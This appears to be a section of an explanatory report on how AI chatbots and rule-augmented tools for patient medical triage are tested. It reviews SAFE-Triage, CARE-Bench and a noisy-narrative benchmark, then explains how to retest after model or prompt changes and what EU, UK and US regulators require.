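Consistency here is the average share of runs that gave a case its most common urgency level. High consistency does not prove that a tool is safe. In the invented chest pain example, a wording that the tool missed in all ten runs would still score a perfect 1.00.

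The rule-augmented tool's perfect score was also inevitable, because a formula always gives the same result for the same data. A language model still chose the advice patients would see, and in that advice the two tools were about equally consistent (0.96 for the rule-augmented tool and 0.95 for GPT-5.2).

The undertriage rates probably overstate both tools' errors, because the reference levels came from triage nurses who had seen the patients and their vital signs, and the tools had access to neither. But the researchers had fitted the formula to the same 10,030 cases, which should have made the rule-augmented tool look better. Confusion between neighboring levels also doesn't explain why it did worse than GPT-5.2. It gave level 3 or a less urgent level to 45.1% of the level 1 patients, compared with 1.9% for GPT-5.2.

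In the small simulation of strokes, heart attacks and blood clots in the lung, the rule-augmented tool did better, undertriaging one of the 12 cases while GPT-5.2 undertriaged three. Twelve cases are too few to overturn the result from 10,030, but the tool that is better overall may still be worse for a particular illness.

The tools differed in their language models and questions as well as in how they set the urgency level, so this comparison doesn't show that rules make triage less safe in general. Noora Health's fixed rules worked about as well as a model that applied the same rules itself.

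SAFE-Triage also has gaps as a test of wording. Heerschap and colleagues repeated identical cases but didn't reword any, and they took the cases from clinicians' notes. Their simulated patients were unusually helpful. GPT-5.2's patient gave short, direct answers and expressed uncertainty only 0.8% of the time. The rule-augmented tool's patient could answer only yes or no, and had to say "no" whenever the record didn't mention a symptom. Tests of follow-up questions should let the patient say "I'm not sure", because real patients are often unsure. All the cases came from patients admitted to the hospital, so we can learn little from these tests about how the tools triage people who could safely have stayed at home.

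### CARE-Bench and the timing of advice

A patient's first message may not contain enough information to assign any urgency level. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, with 500 cases divided into 1,059 stages. A patient might mention only dizziness at the first stage and add more symptoms at a later one. At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far and replies in prose. GPT-5.5 then sorts the reply into one of four actions: asking for information, self-care or monitoring, nonurgent care, or urgent care.

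In a test of 11 models on 269 held-out stages, the models asked for more information only 19.0% of the time when that was the right action. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. When the models didn't ask, they most often recommended a nonurgent appointment. That could harm a patient who stops typing after receiving this advice, before mentioning the symptom that would have changed it.

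CARE-Bench tests whether a model notices that a message is incomplete, which a paraphrase test does not. To calculate its margins of error, Hua and colleagues resample whole cases, so that three stages of one illness don't count as three independent patients. A test of wordings should also resample whole cases.

The benchmark can't give a flip rate, though, because each stage has only one wording and each model answered once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. Its "urgent care" label also covers both same-day care and an ambulance, which would hide a dangerous change between the two.

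GPT-5.5 also rewrote the source material into patient messages. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that these messages may be cleaner than real ones, and say that a good score doesn't show a model is robust to naturally occurring language. A public health doctoral student checked the cases that the software flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. These checks support the reference labels less strongly than a panel of emergency clinicians would.

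The scoring seems sound for urgent cases. On 120 replies, two reviewers agreed with GPT-5.5 about whether the advice was urgent 99.2% and 95.0% of the time. They agreed less often on the exact action (95.0% and 85.0%), especially when a reply mixed questions with advice. A length limit may also have cut off the recommendation in about 9% of replies.

Testers could fairly easily adapt CARE-Bench to test wording. For each stage, they could collect several messages that disclose the same facts, have clinicians check them, and run each one repeatedly. They could then see whether fear or misspellings in a message make a model's reply less likely to include the necessary question.

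### The noisy-narrative benchmark

In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a clean, a moderately noisy and a very noisy description of each of 3,600 sets of symptoms. The very noisy descriptions included digressions, hesitations and informal language. The researchers trained three models to diagnose from clean text and then tested them on all three versions.

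| Noise in the description | Flan-T5 | BERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Heavy | 87.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |

All three lost at least 10 points of accuracy between clean and heavily noisy text. But the published example suggests the versions don't contain the same facts. The clean version of a psoriasis case describes sensitive skin and dented nails. The heavily noisy one adds a rash, terrible itching and hives, and mentions pollen and a new cat. A doctor who read that might well suspect an allergy. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the new clinical information, so the drop is a poor measure of the effect of noise.

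ClinicalBERT scored higher on heavy noise than on medium noise, which also suggests that the levels don't get steadily harder. But the difference could be chance. All nine percentages are consistent with a test set of 240 cases, in which the difference would be six cases.

The benchmark tests diagnosis, so it doesn't directly measure urgency. A model could mistake one harmless rash for another without putting anyone at risk. The three models are also much older and smaller than the chatbots patients use now, and they were trained on only the clean text in this collection. A modern model trained on millions of rambling forum posts might perform far better.

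The design used by Mama and colleagues is still worth borrowing. They made parallel versions of the same case, so a tester could count how often the answer changes between them, which average accuracy doesn't show. For triage, clinicians would first need to remove versions that add or lose facts, and testers would need to replace the invented voices with those of real patients. The sample voice is a forgetful person who keeps saying "oh dear", which is only one of many ways a patient can be hard to follow.

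### Retesting after a change

Adding a short instruction can improve a model's overall score while making it miss more urgent cases. Hua and colleagues tested each model with and without a brief safety instruction. Their overall score is macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the four actions. The table shows results without the instruction first, then with it.

| Model | Overall score | Urgent cases missed |
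|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 → 63.4 | 15.7% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 44.7 → 56.8 | 5.9% → 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.7 → 58.8 | 19.6% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 → 50.3 | 15.7% → 9.8% |

With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score of any model, but it missed more urgent cases than without it. The increase was only four misses out of 51 urgent stages, so it could be chance. Gemini Flash Lite went from three misses to ten, which is less likely to be chance. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have approved the new instruction for both models.

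Developers don't always choose when the model changes. While Heerschap and colleagues were running their simulations, GPT-4o became unavailable, and they had to finish with GPT-5.2. A hospital that rents a model from a supplier could face the same problem while patients are using the tool. The hospital should record the exact model version and, if the supplier allows it, keep the old version running until the new one has passed the test.

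A retest should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose each version undertriages 5 of 300 emergencies. If they are the same five, little has changed. If the two sets don't overlap, the new version undertriages five patients whom the old version did not, even though the total is the same. Repairs need the same check, including those that don't change the model, such as sending only uncertain messages to a second prompt.

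Reusing a test also makes it less informative. Once developers have adjusted the instructions to fix particular failures, success on those cases is weak evidence about how the model will handle new patients. Hua and colleagues keep about half of their final test stages off the public internet and release them only to people who agree not to share them. A hospital could keep its own hidden set of cases and add recent ones from its service before each major update.

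### What regulators require

An annex to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use of AI. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists the main duties for such uses: risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. The list doesn't include variation in wording, but a developer could reasonably treat it as part of accuracy and risk management, since the patient's message may be the tool's only input.

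These duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, they start on 2 August 2028. This category includes medical devices that EU law requires an independent body to assess before sale, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*.

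It is also uncertain which tools will count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft states only that emergency triage systems "may qualify". A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it barely affects the decision (AKOS's *High-risk AI systems* describes the conditions). A general chatbot might also fall outside the entry for emergency triage if its maker doesn't intend it for that purpose, even though people use it that way.

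In Great Britain, developers must determine for themselves whether their software is a medical device, according to *Determining if a technology is a medical device* by the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. Under the MHRA's guidance on symptom checkers, *Appendix 1*, software that only directs users to suitable care, such as a family doctor or the emergency department, is unlikely to be a device. Software that identifies likely conditions may be one, in which case it belongs to class I, the lowest risk class, or to class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis.

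This is an odd place to draw the line for triage, because a chatbot that wrongly tells someone with a heart attack to see a family doctor could fall outside device regulation, but might be covered if it also listed possible illnesses. The appendix doesn't call for any test of different wordings.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a broader view. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. Software for professionals isn't a device if it meets four criteria, including that the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA doesn't consider this criterion met when a decision is critical and urgent, because there is too little time for the review. Many tools for emergency triage nurses would therefore probably count as devices too.

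Being classed as a medical device doesn't guarantee that a triage model is tested at all. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, and its guidance isn't binding. The guidance comes closest to addressing wording when it advises developers of professional software that isn't a device to describe their validation studies well enough for a clinician to spot "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance". People who type in Latin letters or speak a regional dialect could be such a sub-population, but the FDA doesn't tell developers to test whether the same complaint gets the same urgency when these patients word it.
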